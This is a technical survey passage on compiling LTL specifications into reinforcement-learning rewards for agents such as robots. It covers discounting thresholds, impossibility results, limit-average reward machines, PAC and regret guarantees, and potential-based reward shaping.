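Multiplying by (1 − η)/r gives 1 − ηᵇ, the same score as before with η in place of λ. Hasanbeig and colleagues use this conversion to read the highest satisfaction probability from the learned values. Voloshin and colleagues (2023) call the same principle eventual discounting. It removes all dependence on frequency, including the small amount that remains with two discount factors. But a loop without accepting visits is again undiscounted, so Q-learning can get stuck on the wrong values, as it can with the random exit. Starting the Q-table at 0 prevents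 the simplest case, in which standing still keeps an initial value of 1 although it yields no reward.

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023) then generalised the product, the rewards and the discounting together, aiming to learn an optimal policy from fewer samples. Shao's thesis also builds on LDBAs, and gives the difficulty of turning a Rabin condition into a reward as a reason to avoid Rabin automata.

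## Does maximising the reward always satisfy the specification as well as possible?

Suppose the robot can take either of two routes to its goal and earns a reward of 1 on arrival. The risky route takes 10 steps and succeeds with probability 0.8. The certain route takes 20 steps and always succeeds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the risky route is worth 0.8 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.31, and the certain route is worth 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.135. A learner that maximises this reward takes the risky route, although the certain route is more likely to satisfy the specification. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values are 0.73 and 0.83, and the learner takes the certain route.

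The order changes at a discount factor of about 0.978, where γ¹⁰ = 0.8. If the certain route took 200 steps instead of 20, it would be worth only 0.14 at a discount factor of 0.99, and the threshold would rise to about 0.9988. A compiler has to set the discount factor before anyone knows how long or how risky the routes are, so no one can tell at that point whether the value is high enough.

### What a correct translation has to do

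Alur and colleagues define an optimality-preserving translation as a computable function that takes the states S, the actions A, the starting state s₀, the labelling function L and a specification φ, and returns a new specification φ′. Here φ′ is a reward. For every transition function P, the translation must satisfy

Π_opt(M, φ′) ⊆ Π_opt(M, φ), where M = (S, A, s₀, P, L)

and Π_opt(M, φ) is the set of policies that are best for φ in M. In words, every policy that is best for the reward must also be best for the specification. The function does not receive P, so a single reward has to be correct whatever the probabilities turn out to be.

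The definition requires every policy that maximises the reward to satisfy the specification as well as possible. It doesn't require the reverse, so some of the best policies, such as the fastest ones, may earn a higher reward than others. It also doesn't cover policies that only nearly maximise the reward, and these could still satisfy the specification badly.

### Discounted rewards fail even for reaching a goal

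Alur and colleagues prove that no translation of "eventually b" into a discounted reward preserves optimality. Their counterexample has four states: a start, a goal where b holds, a waiting state and a dead end. From the start, the robot can try to reach the goal directly, which succeeds with probability p and otherwise leads to the dead end. Or it can enter the waiting state, from which it moves to the goal with probability w at each step.

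The designer may pick any reward and any discount factor. The proof then picks p and w to defeat that choice:

1. Let p = 1 and w = 0. The dash always reaches the goal and waiting never does, so the reward has to value the dash more highly, by some margin ε.
2. Discounting makes distant rewards negligible. After some number of steps t, all later rewards together are worth at most ε/2.
3. Now make w positive, but so small that the robot will almost certainly still be in the waiting room after t steps. The value of waiting can rise by only slightly more than ε/2, so the dash keeps its lead.
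4. Lower p to just below 1, by too little to remove that lead. Waiting now reaches the goal with probability 1 and the dash with probability p, but the reward still favours the dash.

With a reward of 1 on arrival, p = 0.9 and w = 0.001, a discount factor of 0.99 makes the dash worth 0.9 and waiting worth 0.09. Raising the discount factor to 0.9999 makes waiting worth 0.909, so it correctly ranks above the dash. But if w were 0.0001, waiting would be worth 0.50 even at this higher discount factor, and the dash would again wrongly rank first.

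The proof does not depend on the reward machine having finitely many states, so it also rules out discounted rewards that depend on the entire history. More memory does not help, because a robot in the waiting room has the same history in both environments until discounting has made the remaining rewards too small to matter. A similar proof covers safety specifications such as "never enter O".

### Limit averages measure reaching and avoiding exactly

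Alur and colleagues show that, with limit-average rewards, a two-state machine is enough for "eventually b". It gives a reward of 0 at each step until the robot reaches b, and 1 at each step from then on. A run that reaches b has a limit average of 1, however late it does so, and any other run has 0. A policy's value therefore equals its probability of satisfying the specification. The risky route scores 0.8 and the certain route scores 1, whatever their lengths.

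For a safety specification, the machine gives a reward of 1 until the first violation and 0 afterwards. The running example works like "eventually b", with a reward of 1 for every step in the state "done".

These rewards do not depend on speed. A robot that wanders for a million steps before it reaches the goal scores as well as one that goes straight there. Both satisfy the formula, but its author probably wants the faster one.

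### Why "infinitely often" is harder

For "always eventually b", which requires b to hold infinitely often, Alur and colleagues prove that no limit-average reward machine that reads only labels works in every environment. The obvious machine, which gives a reward of 1 whenever b holds, has the same fault as a fixed reward for accepting visits, because it measures how often b holds rather than whether b holds infinitely often.

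A larger machine could keep giving a reward of 1 for 99 steps after each b. A loop where b holds once every 100 steps would then average 1, as it should, but a loop where b holds once every 10,000 steps would average 0.01. Maximising the average reward would then favour a gamble over this second loop, even if the gamble led to a place where b holds at every step with probability 0.9 and to a dead end otherwise.

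The general proof shows that every finite machine has such a limit. If the machine reads only labels without b, it must eventually repeat a cycle of states, and the same is true if every label contains b. Any cycle with b in every label must have a higher average reward than any cycle without b, since otherwise the machine would fail in an environment that offers a choice between them. The machine has finitely many cycles, so there is a smallest such difference, ε. A loop can then take the machine around a cycle without b many times, produce b once, and return. With enough repetitions, the loop's average reward is within ε/2 of that of the cycle without b, although the loop satisfies the specification. An action that leads, with probability just below 1, to b at every step then earns more but satisfies the specification less often.

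The environment in this proof depends on the machine, because the environment's loop must be too long for the machine's memory. Alur and colleagues therefore left open whether a compiler that knows the states and actions could build a suitable machine for each environment.

### Changing the environment as well as the reward

A compiler may also enlarge the environment, as it does when it builds the product MDP. Alur and colleagues require a sampling-based reduction to be independent of P, and call it step-wise if each step of the new environment takes at most one step in the old one. The random exit to success and the pair of discount factors are both step-wise, but their parameters have thresholds that depend on P. Alur and colleagues therefore classify them as families of reductions, from which the user still has to choose the right member.

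They also show how to replace discount factors that vary from state to state with a single one, the largest factor γ_max. In a state s with a smaller factor γ(s), the new environment ends the run with probability 1 − γ(s)/γ_max, and if the run continues, it multiplies the reward by γ_max/γ(s). Applying this to the two discount factors of Bozkurt and colleagues gives almost the same random exit at accepting states as before.

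Littman and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that tiny changes in probability can drastically change which policy best satisfies a safety specification. This makes it hard for even a cleverer reduction to discounted rewards to avoid the threshold. For example, suppose a robot on a ledge must never leave safe ground. It can wait, which is safe, or jump, which always ends in a violation, so the best policy is to wait forever. If both probabilities change by one in a million, each wait carries that chance of slipping off and each jump has that chance of landing somewhere permanently safe. A robot that waits forever will then eventually slip, so the best policy is to jump at once. That policy has a satisfaction probability of 0 on the original ledge.

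With discounted rewards, if the probabilities change by a small enough amount, a policy that is best in the changed environment is still nearly best in the original one. Alur and colleagues call a reduction robust if policies that are close enough to the best for the reward are also close to the best for the specification. They prove that no robust step-wise reduction turns safety specifications into discounted rewards.

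The proof compares the two ledges. A reduction that does not use P must give both ledges the same reward, and the enlarged environments it produces for them have probabilities that differ by at most one in a million. If that difference is small enough, a policy that is best on the slippery ledge is nearly best for the reward on the firm one. If the reduction were robust, the policy would also be nearly best for the specification on the firm ledge, but it jumps, which is not nearly best there.

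The example rules out more than Alur and colleagues state. Suppose a step-wise reduction to a discounted reward was not robust and preserved only the exactly best policies. The enlarged environment is finite, so it has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, and one of them must be best for arbitrarily small chances of slipping. Discounted values change continuously with the probabilities, so that policy is also best when the chance is zero. The policy would then have to jump on the slippery ledges and wait on the firm one, which is impossible.

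### A machine that records what it has seen

For limit averages, the answer is yes. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024), which also contains the petrol-station proof, constructs an optimality-preserving translation for every ω-regular specification. ω-regular specifications are those of infinite sequences that a deterministic Rabin automaton can recognise, and they include all of LTL.

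The construction is easiest to follow when the compiler knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. The compiler can then find the accepting end components of the product by graph search. However, it would be wrong to give a reward of 1 for every step inside such a component. Suppose a robot has to return to cell 1 infinitely often, and from cell 0 it can either stand still or move to cell 1. The two cells form an accepting end component, but a robot that stood still in cell 0 forever would collect the full reward while violating the specification.

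Le and colleagues therefore use simple accepting end components, which contain exactly one action for each state. In the example, the only action in cell 0 is to move to cell 1. The machine gives a reward of 1 while the robot is in a simple component and follows its actions. If the robot then takes any other action, the machine enters a state where it gives 0 forever. The machine needs only the states of the automaton and this one extra state.

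When the compiler does not know which transitions are possible, the machine has to record them during the run. Its memory has three parts, written (q, f, E):

- q is the current state of the automaton.
- f is a flag that is either up or down.
- E is the set of product transitions that have occurred so far in the run.

At each step, the machine gives a reward of 1 if the flag is up and the transitions in E contain a simple accepting component that includes the current product state. Otherwise it gives 0. The flag goes down if the robot is in such a component and takes an action other than the component's, and the resulting transition is already in E. A new transition raises the flag again, because it may reveal a component that the machine could not identify before.

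In the earlier loop, where b holds once every 10,000 steps, the machine gives no reward during the first round. By the end of that round, E contains the complete loop, and the machine gives 1 at every later step. The loop's limit average is therefore 1 whatever its length, while the gamble on b at every step still averages 0.9. For the car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, the machine starts giving 1 after the car has visited the station and then driven one step along the road. If the car goes back to the station, the machine permanently stops giving 1.

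The proof of correctness has two halves:

1. No policy has a limit average above its satisfaction probability. To average 1, a run has to stay forever in a component that looks accepting according to E. If one of the component's actions could also lead out of it, the robot would discover this with probability 1 by repeating the action forever. The component is therefore a real one, and the run satisfies the specification.
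2. For every policy, some policy has a limit average at least as high as the first policy's satisfaction probability. It copies the first policy until it reaches a real simple accepting component, then follows that component's actions.

The highest limit average therefore equals the highest satisfaction probability. If a policy's limit average is within, for example, 0.01 of the highest, its satisfaction probability is also within 0.01 of the highest.

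These results are consistent with the impossibility theorems. The theorem about "infinitely often" concerns machines that read only labels and have to work in every environment. Le and colleagues' compiler receives the environment's states and actions first, and its machine reads transitions, so the machine can have enough memory for that environment's longest loop. The machine works only in that environment, but the formula can be compiled again for another. The theorems about discounting do not apply to limit averages. The theorem about robust reductions does not apply either, because limit averages are as sensitive to small changes as safety specifications are. In the ledge example, the best choice under a limit-average reward for staying safe also switches from waiting to jumping.

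### How large the memory becomes

A product transition goes from a pair (s, q) to a pair (s′, q′) by an action a. The current automaton state and the transition's label determine q′, so there is at most one transition for each choice of s, q, a and s′. With two environment states, two actions and two automaton states, this gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible transitions. E can be any subset of them, so there are up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets. With two values each for the flag and q, the machine has up to 4 × 65,536 = 262,144 states.

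Many of those states are unreachable, for example because the transitions in E must form a path from the start. If the environment is deterministic, each product state and action has only one outcome, so at most 8 transitions can occur and E has at most 256 values. But the compiler can't identify those 8 transitions in advance.

The number of possible transitions is |S|² × |A| × |Q|, where Q is the set of automaton states, and the number of possible sets of transitions is 2 to that power. The corridor with five cells, two actions and a four-state automaton has 200 possible transitions and about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ sets. A program could store E as a string of 200 bits and search for components during the run, without writing out the whole machine. The learning problem would still be very large, because the learner's table needs separate entries for every value of E it encounters. E is also empty at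 the start of each run, even if the robot has made the same moves in a thousand earlier runs.

Most of this overhead comes from not knowing which transitions are possible. If the walls on a map and the ways an agent can slip are known, a designer may be able to list the possible transitions without knowing their probabilities, in which case the small machine is enough.

### Can a learner find the best policy for a limit average?

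Standard learning algorithms for average rewards usually assume that the environment is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Adding a reward machine often breaks this assumption. For example, once the car has visited the petrol station twice, no action can return the machine to the state that records one visit.

Le and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that works without the assumption. In round k, it calls an existing learner for discounted rewards with a discount factor of 1 − 1/k. The learner has to return a policy within 1/k of the best, with a failure probability of at most 1/k². No single discount factor works for every environment, but this sequence eventually passes the threshold for any given environment. In the example with routes of 10 and 20 steps, it passes the threshold of 0.978 in round 46.

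The failure probabilities over all rounds have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. The product also has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a gap between the best average reward and the next best. Once the discount factor is high enough and the error is small enough compared with that gap, every successful round returns an exactly optimal policy. With probability 1, every round after some point therefore returns an exactly optimal policy. The learner cannot detect when it has reached that point, and the paper reports no experiments.

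Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, instead restrict the problem so that ordinary average-reward learning works. They require a communicating environment and an absolute liveness specification, meaning that any run that satisfies it still does so after any finite sequence of labels is added to the start. "Visit q and p infinitely often" qualifies, but adding "never enter O" disqualifies it. They construct the reward machine so that the product remains communicating, and the robot can learn in a single run without resets. The counterexample for "infinitely often" cannot arise here because it needs a dead end from which the robot never returns.

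Such restrictions also make the speed of learning easier to bound. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) proves that the expected error of one form of average-reward Q-learning falls roughly in proportion to 1/√k after k updates, and applies the result to reward machines. The proof uses a contraction property that can hold only if the best average reward is the same from every state. Tasks with a permanent failed state, where the average is 0, do not meet this condition, so the result does not extend in general to the machines of Le and colleagues.

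### Learning without a reward

Two papers from 2026 present methods that learn the satisfaction probability directly, without translating the specification into rewards. Both focus on reachability, which means reaching a set of target states, because every LTL specification reduces to reaching the accepting end components of a product.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, estimate the transition probabilities in stages with increasingly strict requirements. With probability 1, their algorithm returns only optimal policies after some stage. The theorem of Le and colleagues (2024) also guarantees exactly optimal policies from some round on, although Palasamudram and colleagues describe it as convergence in value only and present their own result as stronger. The practical difference is that Palasamudram and colleagues implemented their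 method. On nine standard benchmarks, the success rate of the learned policy settled at a median of stage 2.

*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) removes the discount from Q-learning. Chang and Bansal fix the table's entries at 1 for target states and 0 for other final states, and update the rest with γ = 1. In the two-route example, the entries would converge to 0.8 and 1. Ordinary convergence proofs rely on a discount factor below 1 to shrink the error at each update. Their proof uses 1 − 1/T instead, where T is the longest expected time to reach a final state under any policy. T must be finite, but the user doesn't need to know its value.

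This requirement excludes any environment where the robot can go forever without finishing. Even the corridor fails the requirement, because the robot can walk back and forth between cells 2 and 3. The usual remedy is to replace each region where the robot can stay forever with a single state, which requires knowing which transitions are possible. Three of the nine benchmarks needed this step before training. Chang and Bansal say the most pressing next step is an extension to arbitrary environments.

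A version that applies each episode's updates in reverse order got within 0.01 of the correct probability on all nine benchmarks. It needed 215 samples on a benchmark where the target is 76 steps away, while the version with updates in the normal order had made no progress after 280 million. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works. On six benchmarks the correct probability is 1, and the first success sets every entry along its path to 1, the correct value. On another, the correct probability is 0.00002, so the initial estimate of 0 is already close enough. The remaining two took about 10,000 and 10 million samples.

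### The open problems of 2021

Alur and colleagues ended with four open problems, of which one still appears to be open:

1. Is there an optimality-preserving translation from LTL to limit-average reward machines? Yes, the machine that records transitions provides one.
2. Is there an optimality-preserving step-wise reduction from LTL to rewards of any kind, with no parameter that depends on P? Yes for limit averages, since the compiler can build the same machine and then take its product with the environment. For discounted rewards the ledge example gives the answer no.
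3. Is there a robust reduction from LTL to discounted rewards if one step of the new environment may take any number of steps in the old one? No answer has appeared. The two papers from 2026 work around discounted rewards, and Chang and Bansal still cite the impossibility of reducing reachability to them. Alur and colleagues warn that even if such a reduction exists, a single step of it might take arbitrarily long to simulate.
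4. Is there a learning algorithm that converges to the best policy for every LTL specification? Yes, the algorithm of Le and colleagues does, although it comes with no bound on how long this takes.

These answers are all for environments with finitely many states and actions. Shao lists guarantees for learning LTL specifications as an open problem for robots with continuous positions and velocities.

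## What can a learner guarantee after a limited amount of experience?

Le and colleagues' algorithm is certain to reach an optimal policy eventually, but the user can't tell when to stop training. A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee provides a stopping point. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm fixes in advance a number of samples N, each of which is one step in the environment. After N samples it returns a policy which, with probability at least 1 − δ, has a satisfaction probability within ε of the highest possible. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them. Algorithms with this guarantee have existed for discounted rewards since the early 2000s.

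Most LTL formulas cannot have a PAC guarantee that covers all environments. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that a formula has such a guarantee if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed number H such that the first H labels of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. For example, "q now and at the next step" is finitary, with H = 2. The running example is not finitary, because the robot may reach q arbitrarily late and still succeed. "Never enter O" and the patrol are not finitary either.

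### Two environments that look the same

The proof uses two environments and the specification "eventually goal". In both environments, a robot begins in a start state with two actions, left and right, and either action leaves it there with probability 1 − p. In the first environment, left leads to the goal with probability p and right leads to a trap with probability p. In the second, left and right are swapped.

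1. In each environment, the best policy reaches the goal with probability 1 by repeating the correct action.
2. Under any policy the robot eventually leaves the start, and the action that takes it to the goal in one environment takes it to the trap in the other. The policy's two satisfaction probabilities therefore add up to 1, so for any ε below one half it can be within ε of the best in only one environment.
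3. Until the robot leaves the start, both environments produce the same data. A learner that has seen no exit therefore has at most an even chance of returning a good policy in at least one of them.
4. The chance of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so the learner fails in that environment with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. This is no more than δ only if

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

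With δ = 0.1, the learner needs at least about 1,600 samples if p = 0.001 and 1.6 million if p = 0.000001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no N is large enough for every environment. A better simulator does not help, because the proof also covers learners that can sample any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

The same pair of environments, with different labels, works for every other formula that is not finitary. For "never enter O", the goal becomes a place where the robot is safe forever and the trap becomes O. Yang and colleagues show that any such formula has a loop of labels that the robot can repeat any number of times without settling the outcome, as it can at the start. Alur and colleagues independently proved in 2021 that no PAC algorithm covers the class of safety specifications. Their proof needs only one safety specification without a guarantee, whereas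 Yang and colleagues' theorem applies to each non-finitary formula separately.

### How published methods behave

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing methods depend on p in this way. They combined each of five reward schemes, taken from the work of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues, with three learning algorithms, including Q-learning. They tested these combinations in the environment with the goal and the trap, using five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. A training run counted as successful if its policy was within 0.1 of the best.

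With Q-learning and the two discount factors of Bozkurt and colleagues, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 at every value of p as the number of samples grew. But the number of samples needed for a 90 per cent success rate rose steeply as p fell. Yang and colleagues call this growth exponential. Each value of p was about a third of the one before, so even growth in proportion to 1/p, as in the lower bound, would be exponential from one value to the next. The other combinations gave similar results, as did a second environment, a grid whose cells often held the robot in place.

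So these methods find good policies given enough samples, but the user cannot tell beforehand how many are enough, because p is unknown.

### Deadlines and discounts

A deadline makes a specification finitary. Suppose the robot in the example has to reach the goal within 40 steps. If p is one in a million, either action reaches the goal with probability at most 0.00004, so choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference. If p is 0.1, the choice matters much more, but the robot soon sees an exit. SPECTRL's tasks are also finitary because its runs have a fixed length.

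For finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues build the product MDP, give a reward of 1 on acceptance, and apply an existing PAC algorithm for tasks of fixed length. With n product states and |A| actions, the number of samples is at most of the order of

(n|A|H³/ε² + n²|A|H⁴/ε) log(1/δ)

apart from constants and further logarithmic factors. For the five-cell corridor with a four-state automaton, a 40-step deadline and ε = δ = 0.1, this comes to nearly 50 billion, for a task that takes six steps. The bound has to cover the worst environment of that size, so nobody would use it to plan a training run. The user can be sure of the assumption, having set the deadline, but a robot that arrives one step late now counts as having failed.

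Discounting is a softer alternative to a deadline. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of LTL in which every temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1 and each run has a value between 0 and 1. "Eventually q" is worth λⁿ if the robot first reaches q at step n, and "never enter O" is worth 1 − λⁿ if it first enters O at step n. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger. On the slippery ledge described earlier, waiting forever has a satisfaction probability of 0, but with λ = 0.99 its discounted value is about 0.9999. With discounting, tiny changes in the probabilities change the values only slightly, and a PAC algorithm exists for every formula in this version of LTL.

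The guarantee is for the discounted value, which can differ considerably from the satisfaction probability. In the earlier choice between a risky route of 10 steps and a certain one of 20, the risky route has the higher discounted LTL value whenever λ is below about 0.978, the same threshold as for a discounted reward. Even a contradictory formula such as "always q, and eventually not q" can have a value of about 0.5. The robot achieves this by leaving q after 69 steps when λ = 0.99, and after 693 when λ = 0.999, so the memory needed to count the steps grows with λ. The formula can still be compiled into a reward machine if all its operators share one discount factor. If the factors differ, the best policy may need unlimited memory, because how long the robot should stay in one place can depend on how long it took to get there.

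Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that objectives with deadlines or discounting are uniformly continuous, and that every uniformly continuous objective has a PAC guarantee. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. The learner can therefore ignore whatever happens after step H. "Eventually q" is not uniformly continuous, because two runs can agree for any number of steps before only one of them reaches q. If a program can compute the score to any accuracy, the guarantee also bounds computing time. Uniform continuity is sufficient for a guarantee but not necessary. It depends only on the objective, so a user can check it without knowing anything about the environment.

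A learner can give a guarantee after limited experience for discounted reward machines and for the reward with two discount factors, but the guarantee covers the reward, not the formula. Raising the discount factors safely above the unknown threshold also lengthens the horizon H. At the value Bozkurt and colleagues used, γ = 0.99999, H is about 460,000 steps for ε = 0.01, and the number of samples grows with a high power of H.

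### Facts about the environment

A user who wants to keep the original formula can supply information about the environment instead. The most common choice is p_min, a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. If p_min is 0.001 and the learner has tried an action in some state 4,603 times without seeing a particular outcome, it can rule that outcome out with 99 per cent confidence. Repeating this for every state and action gives the graph of possible transitions. A graph search on the product then identifies the accepting end components, and the learner only has to find the best way to reach them.

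*Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) compares earlier PAC algorithms by what they assume. Fu and Topcu's 2014 algorithm requires knowing the graph, while Ashok and colleagues' 2019 algorithm requires only p_min. Perez and colleagues later used the mixing time, which is how long the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour.

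In a simulated grid where the robot slips to each side with probability 0.1, a user can read p_min from the code. It is harder to check for a physical robot, because a fault that occurs once in a million steps will probably not appear in 10,000 steps of data. If the true minimum is lower than the stated one, the guarantee no longer holds, and the training data may not reveal this. A mixing time is even harder to know, because it depends on how the whole environment behaves over long periods.

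Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, also assume a known p_min, but they limit how much the learner loses while it trains. If v* is the highest satisfaction probability and vₖ is that of the policy used in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K)

If a learner has an average regret of 0.1 over 1,000 episodes, its policies are expected to succeed in 100 fewer episodes than the best policy would.

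The algorithm handles tasks of the form "reach the goal and avoid the bad states", and reduces other LTL formulas to this form once it has learned the graph. Before each episode, it works out a range of plausible values for each transition probability. It picks the most favourable values in those ranges, computes the best policy for them, and follows that policy until the robot reaches the goal or a deadline passes. If the robot enters a bad state, it goes back to the start. Using the most favourable values makes the robot explore, because actions it has rarely tried have wide ranges and so look promising. Total regret over K episodes grows roughly as √K, so average regret per episode falls roughly as 1/√K, and running a hundred times as many episodes makes the average about ten times smaller.

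The user can stop when the bound on average regret is low enough. Since the average is over all the policies so far, picking one of them at random gives a policy whose expected shortfall equals that average. In practice the bound is very loose. With five states, two actions, δ = 0.1 and deadlines of at most 40 steps, the bound takes more than 3 billion episodes to fall below 0.1. The algorithm does better than its bound. In a grid world, Majumdar and colleagues found that it converged in fewer episodes than the PAC algorithm of Perez and colleagues. Even with a low average, the algorithm may keep producing occasional bad policies forever, provided they become rare enough.

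### A limit on how long success may take

Svoboda and colleagues ask the user to set a limit ℓ on the policy's expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps it takes to reach the target, counting a run that never reaches it as 0. Because ℓ describes the policy the user wants, choosing it cannot introduce a false assumption about the environment. The learner then finds a policy that is nearly the best among those within the limit, using a number of samples polynomial in ℓ, the size of the environment, 1/ε and 1/δ.

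Of the two routes above, the risky one has a distance of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the certain one a distance of 20. With ℓ = 8, the learner must take the risky route, which has a satisfaction probability of 0.8. With ℓ = 20, it can take the certain route, and with values in between, it can choose at random between the two.

The limit works because few successful runs can be much longer than the average. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026), which extends the idea to games against an opponent, shows that with a limit of L, cutting every run off after 2(L + 1)/ε steps changes the probability of success by at most ε/2. The cut-off gives the problem a fixed horizon, which is 420 steps for L = 20 and ε = 0.1.

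The guarantee holds for any ℓ, but the user can't tell whether a larger ℓ would have allowed a better policy. Some environments need an enormous ℓ. If a robot must make nine successful moves in a row, each with probability 0.1, and returns to the start whenever one fails, it takes over a billion steps on average. Svoboda and colleagues also prove that the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to the distance, even if the learner knows the graph, because the only decision that matters may come after many steps. For tasks that never end, the learner still needs the graph to identify which states to reach.

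### A prior over environments

A PAC guarantee has to hold in the worst environment. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment, and aims to do well on average over that prior. Suppose that in the example with the goal and the trap, p is 0.01 with probability 0.99 and one in a million otherwise, and the two directions are equally likely to be correct. After 1,000 samples, there is a probability of about 0.01 that the robot has seen no exit and has to guess. Its overall chance of choosing wrongly is therefore about 0.005, but it is almost one half when p is one in a million.

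*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, published in September 2026 by Hau and Abate, applies this approach to LTL. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible transition probabilities and updates it after every step. To choose an action, it samples environments from the distribution and simulates what would follow in each while tracking the automaton state. The search only approximates the best Bayesian policy, and the evidence for the method is experimental.

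On a slippery 10 × 10 grid, the robot had to visit two places in order while avoiding a third. The Bayesian learner converged after 75 episodes with a success rate of 99.4 per cent, compared with 125 episodes and 96.8 per cent for a model-free learner. It also converged sooner on four of the other five tasks. Part of this advantage may come from the extra rewards it received for progress. Without them, it needed 175 episodes on a task with three places to visit, compared with 125 for the model-free learner. Hau and Abate also used the model to look one step ahead and avoid actions likely to violate the specification, which cut the average number of violations over 40 training episodes from 21.5 to 18.7.

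A user cannot verify a prior from data alone, but can at least state it and try others. Someone who trains robots for many similar buildings may want good average performance, but it is of little use to someone with one building and an unusual floor.

### Reaching the best policy without knowing when

The remaining approach needs no information in advance, but it does not fix the number of samples. The staged method that Palasamudram and colleagues published in May 2026 guesses p_min instead. In stage k, it assumes that p_min is 1/2ᵏ and sets ε and δ to the same value. By stage 10, the guess is below 0.001. Once the guess is below the true value, every later stage has a PAC guarantee, and the policies become exactly optimal when ε is also smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best.

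The user does not know which stage that is. Palasamudram and colleagues give a lower bound on the gap, but with five states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, the decisive stage could come as late as stage 97 under that bound, while the median in their experiments was 2.

Chang and Bansal's undiscounted Q-learning, from October 2026, needs no numerical assumption, only the condition that the robot cannot go forever without finishing, which a user can often check on a map. It also saves memory by storing one value for each state and action instead of an estimate for every possible transition. But the condition cannot yield a bound on the number of samples, because the environments with the goal and the trap satisfy it. In those environments, the robot is certain to leave the start eventually, but this takes 1/p steps on average. If p is one in a million, even an update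 with the exact probabilities is only guaranteed to reduce the error to 0.999999 times its previous value.

The theorem rules out guaranteeing in advance how many samples a learner will need, but the learner can still report afterwards how well it has done. Yang and colleagues call this a best-effort guarantee. The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues stops when its time runs out and returns a policy with a value of ε, which can be as large as 1, in which case it guarantees nothing. Certifying a policy can take far longer than finding it. On a dining philosophers benchmark, Palasamudram and colleagues' policies were optimal from stage 2 on, but the upper and lower bounds on the satisfaction probability began to converge only around stage 16. When Chang and Bansal ran the same method for 36 hours, the bounds had still not converged on seven of the nine benchmarks.

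Someone who needs a policy that is good enough, rather than nearly the best, can test it. If a finished policy completes the running example in all of 59 fresh runs, its satisfaction probability is above 0.95 with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the transition probabilities are. The test cannot rule out a better policy. It also doesn't work for "never enter O" or the patrol, because no finite run can confirm that the robot has satisfied them.

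## How can sparse rewards be made informative without changing the task?

A compiled reward is usually zero until the task is complete. Suppose a task has five stages, and an untrained agent completes each stage with probability 0.1 once it has completed the one before. Only one episode in 100,000 (0.1⁵) then earns a reward, and after 100,000 episodes the agent still has a 37 per cent chance of never having earned one. If every stage earned some reward, and the agent mastered a stage after completing it once, it would need about 10 episodes for each stage, or 50 in all. Real agents need many more successes to master a stage, but the episodes needed for each stage would still add up instead of multiplying.

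In their work on differentiable simulation, Bozkurt and colleagues set a task for a cart with a pole hinged to it. The cart had to bring the tip of the pole to two heights in turn, while limiting its own speed and staying near the middle of its track as often as possible. The task's automaton had three states with 64 transitions each, and only one transition earned a reward. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for training neural-network policies, had learned nothing useful after 100 million steps in any of its five runs.

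### Potential-based shaping

The obvious remedy is a bonus for each advance in the automaton, but some automata can go back as well as forward. Suppose a robot picks up a parcel at q, has to deliver it to p, and loses it if it passes through r on the way:

F (q and X ((not r) U p))

The automaton returns from "carrying" to "waiting for q" when it reads r. Suppose q and r are adjacent, p is four steps from q, and each pick-up and the delivery earn 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 applied from the first pick-up, a robot that goes straight to p earns 1 + 0.9⁴, or about 1.66, while a robot that shuttles between q and r forever earns about 5.26.

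Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, removes this incentive. The designer assigns a number Φ(u), the potential, to each machine state u. Whenever the machine goes from u to u′, the agent receives an extra reward of

γΦ(u′) − Φ(u)

A pick-up raises the potential and the loss of the parcel lowers it again. Over T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(u_T) − Φ(u₀)

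because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the run never ends, or ends in a state with a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(u₀) whatever the robot did. Every policy's value changes by the same constant, so the best policy stays the best. The shaped reward also keeps the faults of the original. If a discounted reward favours a quick, risky route over a slow, certain one, the shaped reward does too.

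The potentials can come from the machine alone. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the reward machine as a small decision process and derive potentials from the values of its states. In the running example, if the agent could take any transition it liked, a discount factor of 0.9 would give values of 0.9 for "waiting for q", 1 for "waiting for p", and 0 for "done" and "failed". A simpler choice, close to one that Camacho and colleagues studied in 2017, is minus the number of transitions left, which gives −2, −1 and 0, with 0 for "failed" because the run ends there. Including the reward of 1 for completion, the robot then receives:

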